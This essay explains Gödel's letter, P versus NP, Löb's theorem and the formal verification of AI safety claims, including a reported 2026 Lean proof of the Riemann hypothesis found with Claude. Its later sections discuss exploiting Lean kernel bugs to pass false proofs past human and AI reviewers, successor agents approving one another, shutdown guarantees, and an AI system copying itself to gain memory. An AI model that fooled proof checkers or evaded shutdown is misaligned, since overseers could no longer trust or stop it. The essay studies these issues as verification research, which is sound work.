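Gödel's example was deciding whether a number is the remainder of some square on division by a given prime. The direct way to test 5 for the prime 10,007 is to square every number from 1 to 5,003 and look for a remainder of 5. But 5 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, so by the law of quadratic reciprocity, 5 is such a remainder exactly if 10,007 leaves the same remainder as some square on division by 5. It leaves 2, and squares leave only 0, 1 or 4, so the answer is no.

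Gödel also wondered how quickly a machine could tell whether a number is prime. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits, so Gödel's hope was justified in that case.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. Gödel's problem is in NP if we measure time in terms of n, because a proof checker can check a proof of n symbols in polynomial time.

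The problem is also **NP-complete**, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Breaking a cipher shows how the translation works. Suppose we have a message and its encrypted version, and want to find the 256-bit key:

1. Write a formula F that describes the rules of the cipher and asserts that, under these rules, some key turns the message into the encrypted version.
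2. If there is such a key, F has a fairly short proof, which names the key and goes through the encryption step by step.
3. If there is no such key, F is false and has no proof.
4. A machine that decides whether F has a short proof therefore decides whether a key exists. We can then ask about keys that start with 0, and continue one bit at a time. After about 256 questions we have the whole key.

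Any problem in NP can replace the cipher, because we only need a program that checks solutions. So if φ(n) grew like kn², P would equal NP. The converse does not hold, because P also allows running times like $n^{100}$, which are useless in practice. Stephen Cook formulated the question of P versus NP in 1971, fifteen years after Gödel's letter.

Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP. If they are right, no machine decides Gödel's question in polynomial time for every formula.

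### Buss's proof of the lower bound

In 1995, Buss published a proof of Gödel's bound that uses a self-referential formula. Suppose a machine M always answers correctly and takes far fewer than n steps. For a small constant δ, let F be a formula equivalent to "M does not accept F, with limit n, within δn steps".

1. If M accepts F within δn steps, then F is false. A false formula has no proof, so M's answer is wrong.
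2. So M does not accept F within δn steps, and F is true. A record of M's run proves this.
3. The record fits into n symbols. F therefore has a proof of the required length, and M should have accepted it. M's answer is wrong in this case too.

The third step is the difficult one. A record that copied the whole tape after every step could be about n² symbols long, and the argument would then rule out only machines that take fewer than about √n steps. Buss divided the tape into blocks of roughly log n squares and described the machine only at intervals of roughly log n steps. This gives about n/log n descriptions of about log n symbols each, or about n symbols in total.

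In a 2009 comment under another translation, *The Gödel Letter*, Buss suggested that Gödel may have had a similar argument in mind. Buss also showed that even a machine that always guesses correctly needs at least about n/log n steps, as Cook had conjectured.

These bounds are very weak, since a machine would need n steps just to write out a proof of length n. Nobody has proved where φ(n) lies between kn and the exponential time of an exhaustive search.

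Buss nevertheless argued that Gödel was too optimistic. His first premise is that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and for Turing machines, even when they work together. His second is that we can express some of this difficulty as questions about whether a formula has a proof of n symbols, where n is not excessively large. He concluded that no machine can reliably answer such questions in kn or kn² steps unless k is excessively large.

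The first premise is very close to what Gödel was doubting, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence that mathematics is hard for machines. In 1995 that evidence included many famous problems that had been open for decades. Ciphers are better evidence, because skilled people have strong reasons to break them and the best ciphers have survived, even though each key would give a short proof of the matching formula. But unlike the questions of number theory, ciphers are designed to be hard.

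### Dean and Naibo's argument about AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They argue that settling open questions will remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason that it is difficult for people. They treat proof discovery as the problem of deciding whether a given statement follows from a list of axioms such as ZFC. No program can do this for every statement. Their argument also relies on the premise that such results about the general problem accurately measure how hard it is to discover proofs.

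Dean and Naibo then considered three successes of AI, in a broad sense of the term:

- In 1996 a theorem prover solved the Robbins problem, which asks whether a certain short list of equations is enough to characterise Boolean algebras.
- In 2016 a program for solving logical puzzles showed that if we colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, then some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² have the same colour. The proof took up about 200 terabytes.
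- A large language model, combined with other methods, found large "cap sets", which are sets of points in a certain finite grid with no three in a line.

Dean and Naibo held that all three results came from brute-force search, in which a program generates candidates and tests them. Each result was a Sigma-one statement, so a single finite object or calculation could confirm it. They concluded that current and foreseeable results of this kind do not count against the view that finding proofs is inherently difficult.

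### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is on Dean and Naibo's list of substantial open questions. A single nonreal zero of the zeta function with real part other than 1/2 would refute it, and a computer could confirm such a zero by calculating with guaranteed margins of error. Computers have checked more than 12 trillion zeros without finding a counterexample.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, and a four-page note. According to Quanta Magazine, Claude's attempts at a version for human readers had run to more than 250,000 pages. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

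*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts, roughly as follows:

1. Certain weighted sums over the primes and their powers up to x, minus their expected values, never rise much above √x anywhere in some very long ranges of x. Each range goes from a number Y to $Y^{3/2}$, and Y can be as large as we like.
2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would push these sums over that limit somewhere in the ranges. So there is no such zero.
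3. Nonreal zeros come in pairs that lie symmetrically on either side of the line. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, so there are none on the left either.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first part, which uses much of modern number theory and chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

### How people checked it

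*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed, eight days before the release, for checking any AI-generated Lean proof. Does the theorem written in Lean mean the same as the one mathematicians state in words? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that theorem? And does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that tests each step? On 21 November, the communities around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the proof met all four criteria. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which came from Mathlib, so it was not a concern.

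Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled every file within hours of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes his 61.6-gigabyte export of the proof in a bare format that separate checking programs can read. A checker called nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, or more than 300 megabytes per second. Lean's own kernel, which runs on a single thread, was still checking the proof that evening but had accepted it by the time of the joint statement.

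Sutherland used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, to run these checks on a proof that Anthropic's model had helped to find. This is not a worry, because the verdict doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. The checkers are ordinary programs written by different people, and dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same export file.

Checking an informal proof is much slower. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying it for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models.

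### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers first tried to shrink Alpöge's code by deleting whatever the final theorems did not use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this could remove only about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument made up 6.6% of the code, and the rest built the tools for it, including many established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

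Rewriting the proof shortened it far more. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by the next day six kernels had accepted the 76,000-line version and a comparison program had confirmed that its theorems match the original statements exactly. This version uses the same three axioms as the original, so the reduction did not come from stronger axioms. The first proof anyone finds of a statement may be far longer than the shortest one.

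Lean verifies the complete proof in minutes, but mathematicians are still trying to understand the argument. As of early December, nobody has published a complete version that people can follow. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide, with help from AI models, that reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking hypotheses, but the guide does not yet prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but omits the proof of one essential estimate.

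### Worst cases and actual problems

This proof does not fit Dean and Naibo's account of what AI can do. The Riemann hypothesis is not a Sigma-one statement in any form known before the proof, and no finite search for an example or a counterexample could have established it. The statement "the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in Lean" is Sigma-one, but the same is true of every theorem proved in Lean, so this doesn't pick out an easy kind of result.

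"Brute force" is also a doubtful description. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching deeply through possible moves. But Claude could not have searched through all possible proofs. Even if each of the 76,000 lines had only ten characters, there would be more than $10^{900{,}000}$ strings of that length. Claude must have ignored almost all of them, and choosing which possibilities to ignore is a large part of what mathematicians do. Alpöge also guided the work for months. We could still call this generating and testing candidates, but that phrase would also describe most human research.

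Zador's data suggest that breadth was important. He used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew on 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest of the five. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic, so these figures are rough.

Dean and Naibo are still right that no program can decide every question of provability, because that is a theorem. Their argument is weak where it assumes that the difficulty of the general problem measures the difficulty of the questions mathematicians ask. Other NP-complete problems already gave reason to doubt this, since programs routinely solve logical puzzles from industry with millions of variables, although nobody knows a method that is fast for all such puzzles.

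For the same reason, the proof gives almost no information about φ(n), which depends on the hardest formula for each n. A proof of one formula, however long, puts no limit on how long the hardest formula takes. AI systems could settle every famous conjecture in number theory and still be unable to find the key to a good cipher. That would be compatible with P ≠ NP, which does not imply that any particular conjecture is hard.

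Claude also lacks the ability of Gödel's machine to answer "no" as reliably as "yes". Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported in August 2026 that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though Anthropic published a related result from the attempt. According to Zador, the mathematician Terence Tao said in October that the problem was beyond current AI, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof appeared about five weeks later. A failed search by an AI system, or a confident forecast that it will fail, is therefore weak evidence that no proof of manageable length exists.

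A failed search would be more useful if it ended with a short certificate that F has no proof of up to n symbols, which others could check as easily as a proof. Nobody knows how to produce such certificates for every formula. Because Gödel's problem is NP-complete, they would exist only if every problem in NP had similar certificates for its "no" answers. For example, whenever no key fits a given message, there would have to be a quickly checkable proof of that. Most researchers doubt that every problem in NP has such certificates, but proving them right would also prove that P ≠ NP.

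## How far must the axioms behind a proof be trusted?

If a consistent theory containing Q proves a Pi-one statement, the statement is true, even if some of the theory's axioms are false. Suppose such a theory T proves "for every n, P(n)" but P(n) is false for some number n. Then Q refutes the statement, by Sigma-one completeness, and so does T, because it contains Q. T would therefore prove both the statement and its negation, which is impossible because T is consistent, so P(n) is true for every n.

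For example, suppose someone proves Goldbach's conjecture from ZFC plus an axiom about enormous infinite sets. A sceptic who thinks no such sets exist should still accept the conjecture, provided they agree that the axioms are consistent.

### Claims that something eventually happens

Consistent axioms can still prove a false Sigma-one statement, such as "program M halts" when M runs forever. The standard example is T + not-Con(T), the theory T with the added axiom that T is inconsistent. Like the enlarged version of ZFC described earlier, it is consistent if T is, but it falsely proves that a search for a contradiction in T halts.

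In the comments on Aaronson's *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, a reader doubted that PA could be consistent and still prove something false. The reader argued that if PA proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the theorem were false, PA could also verify the counterexample. The argument works, but only because Fermat's Last Theorem is a Pi-one statement. Aaronson replied with the example of PA + not-Con(PA), which he called a "self-hating theory".

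To trust a proof in T that M halts, we need to know that T proves no false Sigma-one statements. The same assumption is enough for Pi-two statements such as "M halts on every input". If the claim includes a time limit, T only needs to be consistent, because "M halts within a million steps" is a bounded claim that Q can prove or refute, and "M answers every request within a million steps" is Pi-one.

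The false axiom in T + not-Con(T) does not even add new Pi-one theorems, if T contains PA. Suppose that T + not-Con(T) proves a Pi-one statement A:

1. T proves "if A is false, then T is consistent".
2. T also proves "if A is false, then T proves not-A", by the formalised version of Sigma-one completeness.
3. Putting these together inside T gives "if A is false, then T proves Con(T)".
4. T can prove the second incompleteness theorem, so it proves "if A is false, then T is inconsistent".
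5. Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other unless A is true, so T proves A.

### The ladder of consistency statements

If we are unsure whether T is consistent, adding Con(T) as an axiom does not help, since the new theory is consistent only if T is. But someone who already trusts T can use the axiom to prove more. Repeating the step gives a ladder of theories:

$$T_0 = T, \qquad T_{i+1} = T_i + \mathrm{Con}(T_i).$$

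If the theories are consistent, each proves a Pi-one statement that the previous one does not, namely that the search for a contradiction in the previous theory never ends.

A theory T can be consistent even though T + Con(T) is not. For example, PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so adding its consistency statement produces a contradiction. Adding Con(T), then the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on, never produces an inconsistency if T proves no false Sigma-one statements. If T + Con(T) proved a false Sigma-one statement σ, then T would prove "T is inconsistent or σ", which is also Sigma-one and false. The same argument applies at every later step. As Aaronson points out, anyone who believes that PA is sound has to accept Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)) and so on.

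The sequence of theories continues past the whole numbers, using **ordinals**, which extend counting into the infinite. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is written ω. $T_\omega$ contains all the axioms of $T_0$, $T_1$, $T_2$ and so on, and $T_{\omega+1}$ is $T_\omega$ + Con($T_\omega$). There are also theories for ω + 2, ω + 3 and far beyond.

### Turing's theorem

In his Princeton doctoral thesis, published in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Alan Turing asked how much this ladder can prove. He describes a sequence of theories "each more complete than the preceding". His main result is that for every true Pi-one statement, some version of $T_{\omega+1}$ proves it.

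Con($T_\omega$) has different versions because $T_\omega$ has infinitely many axioms. To write it as a statement of arithmetic, we have to specify a program that lists those axioms. Two programs can print the same list even though T cannot prove that they do, and the resulting consistency statements may then differ in strength.

Suppose that a program M runs forever. In Aaronson's account of the proof, another program, P, works as follows:

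1. Print the axioms of T.
2. For t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, run M for t steps. If M has not halted, print Con($T_t$).
3. If M has halted, print instead "the theory whose axioms P prints is consistent".

P can refer to itself by the same kind of construction that Gödel's sentence uses. Since M never halts, P prints exactly the axioms of $T_\omega$. Adding the axiom that the theory P prints is consistent gives a version of $T_{\omega+1}$, which proves that M never halts. If M halted, P's theory would contain a statement of its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem.

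The theorem does not give us a way to find out whether M halts. We can write down P for any program M, including one that halts, and the resulting theory always proves that M runs forever. If M halts, the theory is inconsistent, and it proves that M runs forever only because it proves everything. We therefore have to know whether M halts before we can know whether to trust the theory.

Logicians call a description of how to reach a given ordinal, such as the program P, an **ordinal notation**. Turing's proof encodes the truth of the Pi-one statement in the notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* points out that the argument doesn't use the infinitely many consistency axioms. A shorter trick with the same effect uses a program that prints the axioms of T and adds 0 = 1 if M ever halts. If we assume that the theory it prints is consistent, it follows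 immediately that M never halts.

In 1962 Solomon Feferman strengthened the step from each theory T to the next by adding axioms of the form "for every n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)" instead of Con(T). With suitable notations, the resulting theories prove every true statement of arithmetic, not just the Pi-one statements. But choosing the right notation is again at least as hard as recognising that the statement is true. Feferman also showed that adding only consistency statements can prove every true Pi-one statement along a single path of notations. He and Clifford Spector then proved that not every path does this, and that the paths that do are more complicated than the set of all notations.

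### Löb's theorem

Con(T) says only that T does not prove a contradiction. A theory that fully trusted its own proofs would also prove "if T proves A, then A" for every statement A. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent theory containing PA can't do this:

*If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.*

In other words, T can vouch for its proofs of A only if it already proves A. There is a short derivation from the second incompleteness theorem:

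1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves A, then A" but does not prove A.
2. T + not-A is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of A in T.
3. T + not-A proves "T does not prove A". This follows from the axiom not-A and the statement in line 1.
4. T can carry out the reasoning in line 2, so T + not-A proves that T + not-A is consistent.
5. The second incompleteness theorem rules this out, so T proves A after all.

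Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about a sentence H that is equivalent to "T proves H". T proves "if T proves H, then H", so by Löb's theorem T proves H. Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is unprovable if T is consistent.

The theorem applies even to Pi-one statements. If PA does not prove Goldbach's conjecture, then PA cannot prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true". We know that this conditional is true because PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA + Con(PA) proves "if PA proves A, then A" for every Pi-one statement A, because it can formalise the argument that the Pi-one theorems of a consistent theory are true.

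### Trusting a successor's proofs

A program might be designed to act only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. Before handing over to a faster copy that follows the same rule, it would need a proof that handing over is safe. It can prove that if the copy takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b really is safe, it also needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T can already prove safe. The program would have to find those proofs itself, one action at a time, which defeats the purpose of handing over.

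Löb's theorem still lets the program accept a proof that the copy shows it, because once the program has checked a proof of A in T, it has itself proved A. The difficulty is approving all the copy's future proofs in advance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, studied this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Their report is about "tiling agents", which LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes as agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same. They found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

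One simple way around it is to go down the ladder. Suppose "b is safe" is a Pi-one statement. A program that reasons in $T_{10}$ has Con($T_9$) as an axiom, so it can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in $T_9$. That successor can approve one that uses $T_8$, and so on. But each generation has a weaker theory than the last, and a program that reasons in $T_0$ cannot approve any successor in this way. Starting at $T_\omega$ or higher allows a longer chain, but the chain still ends because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

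Other researchers replaced proof with probability. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* lists several attempts:

- Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013) let a system assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. This avoids part of the obstacle but has technical problems of its own.
- Fallenstein and Soares (2015) studied "Vingean reflection", which is reasoning about a successor too capable for anyone to predict its individual actions.
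- Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) introduced logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It avoids the sharpest forms of the problem but needs far too much computation for practical use.

More recent work mostly continues in this direction. In the discussion under *Seeking collaborators*, one participant says they lost interest in the Löbian approach because the results from probabilistic tiling seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that does not know exactly which action its future self will choose. If the agent's assumption that the choice will be the best one is off by at most ε, then no self-modification looks more than ε better than leaving itself unchanged. The error does not grow during the argument, but it has to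 shrink to zero as the agent learns, and the result does not guarantee that it will.

It is also unclear how much the Löbian obstacle matters. People trust their future selves on evidence short of proof, and a machine might manage with similar evidence. The case for proof is strongest for a system that modifies itself very often. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, a billion changes would corrupt them about a thousand times. But a system that does not act on formal proofs, such as a language model, does not face the obstacle in this form.

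### What a proof checker assumes

Using a proof checker such as Lean's kernel also means trusting some axioms. Lean's logic is a type theory in which every object belongs to a type, and the types belong to an endless series of "universes", each larger than the one before. This logic is stronger than ZFC. Work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro shows that it is consistent if and only if ZFC is consistent with the added axioms that there are at least k inaccessible cardinals, for every whole number k. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets built up in stages below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. If ZFC proved that one exists, it would therefore also prove Con(ZFC), which it cannot do unless it is inconsistent.

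Each Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so a theorem of arithmetic that Lean accepts also follows from ZFC with finitely many inaccessible cardinals. If the theorem is Pi-one, it is true as long as that theory is consistent. The Riemann hypothesis is Pi-one in Lagarias's form, so mathematicians can accept its Lean proof without believing that inaccessible cardinals exist. Sutherland's audit of that proof found only three axioms beyond the basic rules of the type theory: the axiom of choice, the principle that equivalent propositions are equal, and a principle for treating equivalent objects as equal.

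Trusting a computer-checked proof also means trusting the software. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, someone who uses an external checker still relies on its developers having written it correctly, and on the compiler or interpreter that runs it. Two bugs in July 2026 showed that this is a practical concern. One was in the Lean kernel and was fixed on 22 July (Lean, 2026), after Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of anything, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. As the Lean and Mathlib communities explain, the checks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were safe from such attacks because they used an exported file that contained no running code.

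The second bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers released a fix an hour later, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The external checker nanoda did not have this bug but had another, and Lean reports that Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both. Agreement between independent checkers is therefore weaker evidence when someone may be trying to fool all of them.

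*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that reviewers, including Claude, could easily see the cheating in Kumar's proof. The post also describes a bet on whether a false Lean proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and Breitner concluded that the real solution was a checker that has itself been proved correct.

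Carneiro had proved that Lean's logic is sound, but his proof no longer applied directly after a redesign, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains. In January 2026, POPL's *Lean4Lean: Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* reported that nobody had formalised a soundness proof. By November, two checkers had correctness proofs relative to set theory: Breitner's con-leche and a related one, con-ron.

For a Pi-one statement A, this guarantee works as follows:

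1. Con-leche accepts a proof of A. This is a finite computation, so set theory proves that it happens.
2. Set theory also proves that whatever con-leche accepts is true. It therefore proves A.
3. If set theory is consistent, A is true.

Here "set theory" must mean something stronger than ZFC, at least if con-leche accepts Carneiro's Lean proof that ZF is consistent. If ZFC could prove that con-leche accepts only true statements, it would also prove Con(ZF), and hence its own consistency.

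The guarantee covers only wrongly accepted proofs. A checker that rejected everything would satisfy it too, so tests are still useful. In a late November round of the Kernel Arena, a set of tests run by Lean, con-leche accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs and 144 of the 150 valid ones, and declined to judge the other six. Several checkers without a correctness proof got all 247 right, but that doesn't guarantee they would reject the next invalid proof someone constructs.

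A proof that a checker's code is correct does not cover the compiler or the hardware, which are probably a bigger risk than the axioms. The soundness failures of July 2026 were programming mistakes, whereas nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC in about a century of use.

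## Can "this AI system never takes a catastrophic action" be a Pi-one claim?

If the axioms are consistent and the checker is correct, a proved Pi-one statement is true. But "this AI system never takes a catastrophic action" is an English sentence, and before anyone can prove it formally, someone has to replace the system, its surroundings and the word "catastrophic" with things a computer can calculate.

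### Building the formal claim

The formal version needs four parts:

- a starting state, where a state is a finite record of everything in the model, such as the contents of the system's memory and the condition of its surroundings;
- a finite list of inputs that the system can receive at each step, such as messages or sensor readings;
- a computable update rule, which gives the next state from the current state and the input;
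- a computable test, Bad, which picks out the catastrophic states.

The claim is then:

*For every time t and every input sequence of length t, the state after those inputs is not Bad.*

For any given input sequence, a computer can apply the update rule t times and then run the test, and this always finishes. A single number can encode the whole sequence, so the claim is Pi-one. If the claim is false, one input sequence and the record of its run refute it.

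Suppose an AI system controls the gate of a reservoir that starts empty. Each day brings 0, 1 or 2 units of rain. If the level is then 5 or more, the system releases one unit. A state is Bad if the level at the end of the day is above 10. Nine days with 2 units of rain each give the levels 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, so this sequence refutes the claim that the reservoir never floods.

If the system releases two units instead of one, the claim is true and has a short proof. Suppose the level is at most 4 at the end of some day. The next day's rain raises it to at most 6. If it is 5 or 6, the release lowers it to 3 or 4. So that day also ends with the level at most 4, and by induction no day ends with it above 4.

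A language model has a computable update rule too. Its weights are a fixed list of numbers, and the computer uses them in a finite calculation to produce each piece of text. If the computer picks words at random, we can treat the random numbers as extra inputs.

Some safety claims about very short programs have no known proof. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a version of the Goldbach program that opens a safe if it finds a counterexample. Pérez-Acle ran it for a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed closed. A similar program, testing the false claim that every square is below a million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

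### Adding chance

So far we have asked whether the reservoir floods in the worst possible weather. We could instead suppose that 0, 1 and 2 units of rain are equally likely each day, whatever happened before. A computer can then find the exact probability of a flood by day t by counting how many of the $3^t$ possible sequences cause one. For the system that releases one unit, only one of the 19,683 possible nine-day sequences causes a flood.

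"The probability of a flood by day t never exceeds 1%" is therefore Pi-one. It is false for this system. The smallest counterexample is t = 15, since the probability is 0.74% by day 14 and 1.14% by day 15.

The claim is still Pi-one if a computer can only approximate the probabilities, as long as it can do so to any desired precision. If the probability exceeds 1% for some t, a precise enough calculation will show it. Lagarias's inequality is Pi-one for the same reason.

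Small changes in wording can change the form, though. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) classifies claims about the average outcome of programs that make random choices. If we count a flood as 1 and no flood as 0, the average outcome is the probability that a flood ever happens. The claim that this probability is above 1% is Sigma-one, so the claim that it is at most 1% is Pi-one. But the claim that it is *below* 1% is Sigma-two, which means it has the form "there is an n such that for every m, P(n, m)". The probability of a flood by day t could stay below 1% on every day but get arbitrarily close to it, and then the probability that a flood ever happens would be exactly 1%. To rule this out, we have to claim that there is a limit below 1%, such as 0.99%, that the probability by day t never exceeds.

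### Shutdown orders and secrets

"The system always eventually obeys a shutdown order" becomes:

*For every input sequence that ends in a shutdown order, there is a number n such that the system is off within n steps, whatever inputs follow.*

For a given n, a computer can try all possible inputs for the next n steps, since there are finitely many, so the claim is Pi-two. Watching the system ignore an order for a year would not refute it, because the system might still shut down tomorrow. Pérez-Acle proves that no general method can rewrite claims of this kind, such as "the program eventually answers every request", in Pi-one form.

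Adding a deadline makes the claim Pi-one. "The system is off within 1,000 steps of every order" is refuted if the system is still on 1,000 steps after any order. The deadline also makes the claim more useful, since an operator who needs to stop a system can't wait indefinitely. As with any Pi-one claim, a proof of it can be trusted if the axioms are consistent.

Adding chance to the version without a deadline does not make it simpler. The results in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* imply that "after this order, the system shuts down with probability 1" is Pi-two. "The average time until it shuts down is finite" is Sigma-two for one order and Pi-three, one level higher, if it must hold for every order.

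Some prohibitions are also Pi-two. Pérez-Acle considers a program that holds a secret and must publish the same sequence of numbers whatever the secret is. Suppose the program has published a number with one secret and nothing so far with another. This isn't necessarily a leak, because the second run may be slower, and the observer in Pérez-Acle's model can't see a clock. If the observer can see a clock, any difference between the two runs at the same moment is a leak, and the claim is Pi-one.

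### Safety and liveness

Since the 1970s computer scientists have distinguished **safety properties**, which mean that something bad never happens, from **liveness properties**, which mean that something good eventually happens. The usual definition of liveness comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. (If the program stops, its last state repeats forever.) The two kinds of property are then:

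- **Safety:** every run that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right.
- **Liveness:** every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property.

"The reservoir never floods" is a safety property, because a flood on day 9 violates it whatever happens on day 10. "The system eventually shuts down" is a liveness property, because at any point the system could still shut down later. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. For example, "the system saves its work and then shuts down" combines "it never shuts down with unsaved work" and "it eventually shuts down".

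Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove a safety property, we look for an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and that every step preserves, such as "the level is at most 4". To prove a liveness property, we look for a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever, such as the number of tasks left to finish before shutdown.

Safety claims are usually Pi-one, but not always. "The system never prints the number of a program that runs forever" is a safety property, since a violation happens at a definite moment. But no computation can confirm every violation, because confirming one means showing that a program runs forever. The claim amounts to "every program whose number the system prints eventually halts", which is Pi-two. If we replace "runs forever" with "halts" in the original claim, it becomes Pi-one, because anyone can confirm a violation by running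 the printed program until it halts. So a safety claim is Pi-one if a computation can confirm every bad state, even if the test for Bad never finishes on some states that aren't bad.

### Real computers have finite memory

Someone could object, correctly, that real computers have only finitely many states, so questions about what they ever do are decidable. If a closed machine (one that receives no inputs) has N possible states, it must repeat one within N steps, and from then on it loops. Running it for N steps therefore settles whether it ever reaches a bad state. If the machine has inputs, a program can list the states the machine can reach in one step, then in two, and so on until no new ones appear. This is easy for very small machines. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 machines in one family with three states and found that 1,850 of them never perform the forbidden operation.

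But one gigabyte of memory is 8 × 10^9 bits, which allows $2^{8 \times 10^9}$ states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. Even 34 bytes of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

No cleverer method is fast in every case. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is correct for every program with m bits of state must take $2^m$ steps on some of them, up to a constant factor. The difficult program does the opposite of what the checker predicts, like the program D in Turing's proof. The same argument shows that the checker needs about as much memory as the programs it checks. These limits apply to the worst case, and a particular program can be much easier to verify. The proof about the reservoir takes four sentences, and it would be no longer if the levels went up to a trillion.

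Incompleteness still matters for finite machines because it affects the length of the proofs. "This machine never reaches a bad state" is equivalent to a claim about its first N steps, which even Q proves or refutes, so ZFC settles the safety of every finite machine. But a machine with one gigabyte of memory could go through all strings of up to a billion symbols and open a floodgate if one of them proves a contradiction in ZF. (With 20 symbols, each string takes at most 5 billion bits, which leaves 3 billion for the proof checker.) "The floodgate stays closed" is then the finite consistency statement Con_ZF(10^9).

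If ZF is consistent, PA can prove this statement by checking about $10^{1.3 \text{ billion}}$ strings, and on Friedman's view PA may have no proof that is much shorter. ZF has far shorter proofs of such statements, and ZF + Con(ZF) needs only a few lines. Whether anyone can write down a proof that the machine with a gigabyte of memory is safe therefore depends on the axioms. If the machine had unlimited memory, ZF could not prove it safe.

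Proofs about real software also usually leave out the memory limit, because this makes them shorter. The proof about the reservoir covers every day without counting states. Such a proof establishes the Pi-one claim for unlimited memory, and incompleteness fully applies to that claim. A version of the Goldbach program limited to a gigabyte of memory would eventually run out of memory, but nobody knows how to prove it safe except by checking an impossible number of cases or by proving something close to Goldbach's conjecture.

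The objection also holds only if memory has a fixed limit. An AI system that can rent storage or copy itself to other computers can use more memory than it started with.

### Is there a test for "catastrophic"?

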